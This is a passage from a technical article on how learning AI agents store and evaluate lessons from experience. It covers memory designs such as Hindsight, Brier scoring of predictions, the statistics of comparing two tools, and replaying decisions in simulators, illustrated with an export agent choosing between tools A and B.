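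The Anti-Persistence design of Wang and colleagues, which keeps trajectories and discards the advice drawn from them, did go through repeated learning, with the agent's memory growing in each of ten rounds of training tasks. The design stores each attempt's raw result separately from the reward it uses to choose how to process old trajectories, so changing the reward can't alter the record of what happened. On average, it needed fewer model calls than the three alternatives that kept trajectories, lessons or both. This study did not test for outcome bias either.

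Hindsight, the memory system with two dates per fact, sorts what it stores into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries and opinions. Each opinion has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which rises with supporting evidence and falls with contrary evidence. For the export agent, "A returned an error" would be an experience and "A is unreliable" an opinion. *HINDSIGHT* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which every summary also shows how many facts support it, with quotations.

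A language model does the sorting, and it could file "the export failed because the file was too large" as a fact. Hindsight also stores links between causes and effects that a language model identifies. Each link gets the maximum weight, so the search favors it over weaker links. An invented cause could therefore become easier to retrieve than the plain record of the error.

Hindsight's published tests measure whether it can find and combine what people said, not whether it draws fair lessons from decisions. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversations, a small open model answered 39.0% correctly with the whole conversation in its prompt and 83.6% with Hindsight. In a demonstration, a user says that a project with React, a programming tool, "worked great", and the agent forms the opinion that React is a good choice. When the user later reports that the project became hard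 to maintain, the agent's confidence in that opinion drops. This change is reasonable, because both reports are some evidence about React. But the demonstration doesn't show whether Hindsight would treat a bad result differently if the decision behind it had been sound rather than careless.

### Scoring predictions over many results

If the agent records a probability before each result, a developer can judge its predictions without deciding what any single result means. The Brier score, which Li and colleagues used to measure accuracy, is

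(p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the agent gives A an 85% chance and A fails, the score is 0.85², or 0.7225. If A succeeds, it is 0.15², or 0.0225. When A really does succeed 85% of the time, the average is

0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225 = 0.1275

A mistaken forecaster who gave A only 60% would score 0.36 on the night of the failure, much better than the agent's 0.7225. On average, though, that forecaster would score 0.19. For any prediction p and true success rate q, the expected score is

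(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part of the expected score is smallest when the prediction equals the true rate, and the second part comes from unavoidable chance. This makes it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by stating anything other than the true probability.

It takes many runs to tell reliably from average scores which forecaster is better. The forecaster who said 60% has the better score 15% of the time after one run, and still does about 7% of the time after 20 runs.

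Comparing the tools themselves takes longer. A common standard is 80% power with a 5% two-sided test, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tools are equally reliable. To tell 85% from 60% by this standard, the number of runs needed per tool is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.60)² ≈ 46.1

or 47 after rounding up. The 47 runs with B would cost about 12 more failed exports than the same number with A. Telling 85% from 80% would take about 900 runs per tool. The export agent already has 200 runs of each tool in its log, so it doesn't need this experiment, but an agent with two new tools would.

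Few agents make the same choice hundreds of times, so a developer can pool different decisions that had similar predictions. Of 200 decisions with a predicted success rate of 85%, about 170 should succeed, and chance would rarely push the number below 160. A much lower count would show that the agent is overconfident, whatever explanation it gave for each failure.

Good predictions do not guarantee good choices. An agent that always calls B and predicts a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, yet it uses the worse tool. This mistake is visible only if the record also includes a prediction for the tool the agent rejected and someone occasionally tries that tool. The calculations also assume that the tools don't change and that failures are independent, but ten failures during one outage are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. No published study seems to have used prediction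 scores like these to decide which lessons a learning agent should keep.

### Running the same decision again

In a simulator or a test copy of a system, a developer can compare A and B without waiting for similar decisions to come up. The developer returns the agent to a saved state, as in the replay method described earlier, but runs each choice many times from there instead of once. Repeated runs are necessary because chance events can differ and the agent may act differently after the same choice.

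The meaning of the comparison depends on what the saved state includes. If it includes A's outage, which began at 1:40, every replay with A will fail, while B will succeed in about 60% of replays. The developer may conclude that B was the better choice, and the large number of runs will make that conclusion look solid. But the agent did not know about the outage, so these replays only repeat its bad luck. To judge the decision, each replay has to draw the hidden conditions again, in proportion to how likely they were given the agent's evidence. On most simulated nights A would be working, and it would succeed about 85% of the time.

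Replays that keep the outage are still useful for finding out what caused the failure, for example by trying a smaller file.

Both kinds of replay can require many runs. Detecting a difference as large as the one between A and B takes roughly 94 runs, and an attempt may contain dozens of decisions. Many real actions can't be repeated, because a second payment or a second email to a customer has its own consequences. A simulator avoids those consequences, but its results are only as accurate as its assumptions about how often tools fail.

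Learning agents have used simpler versions of this idea. In the early-experience experiments described above, for example, they tried alternatives to an expert's actions. Those experiments did not repeat runs with fresh hidden conditions to check whether a lesson came from bad luck rather than a bad decision.
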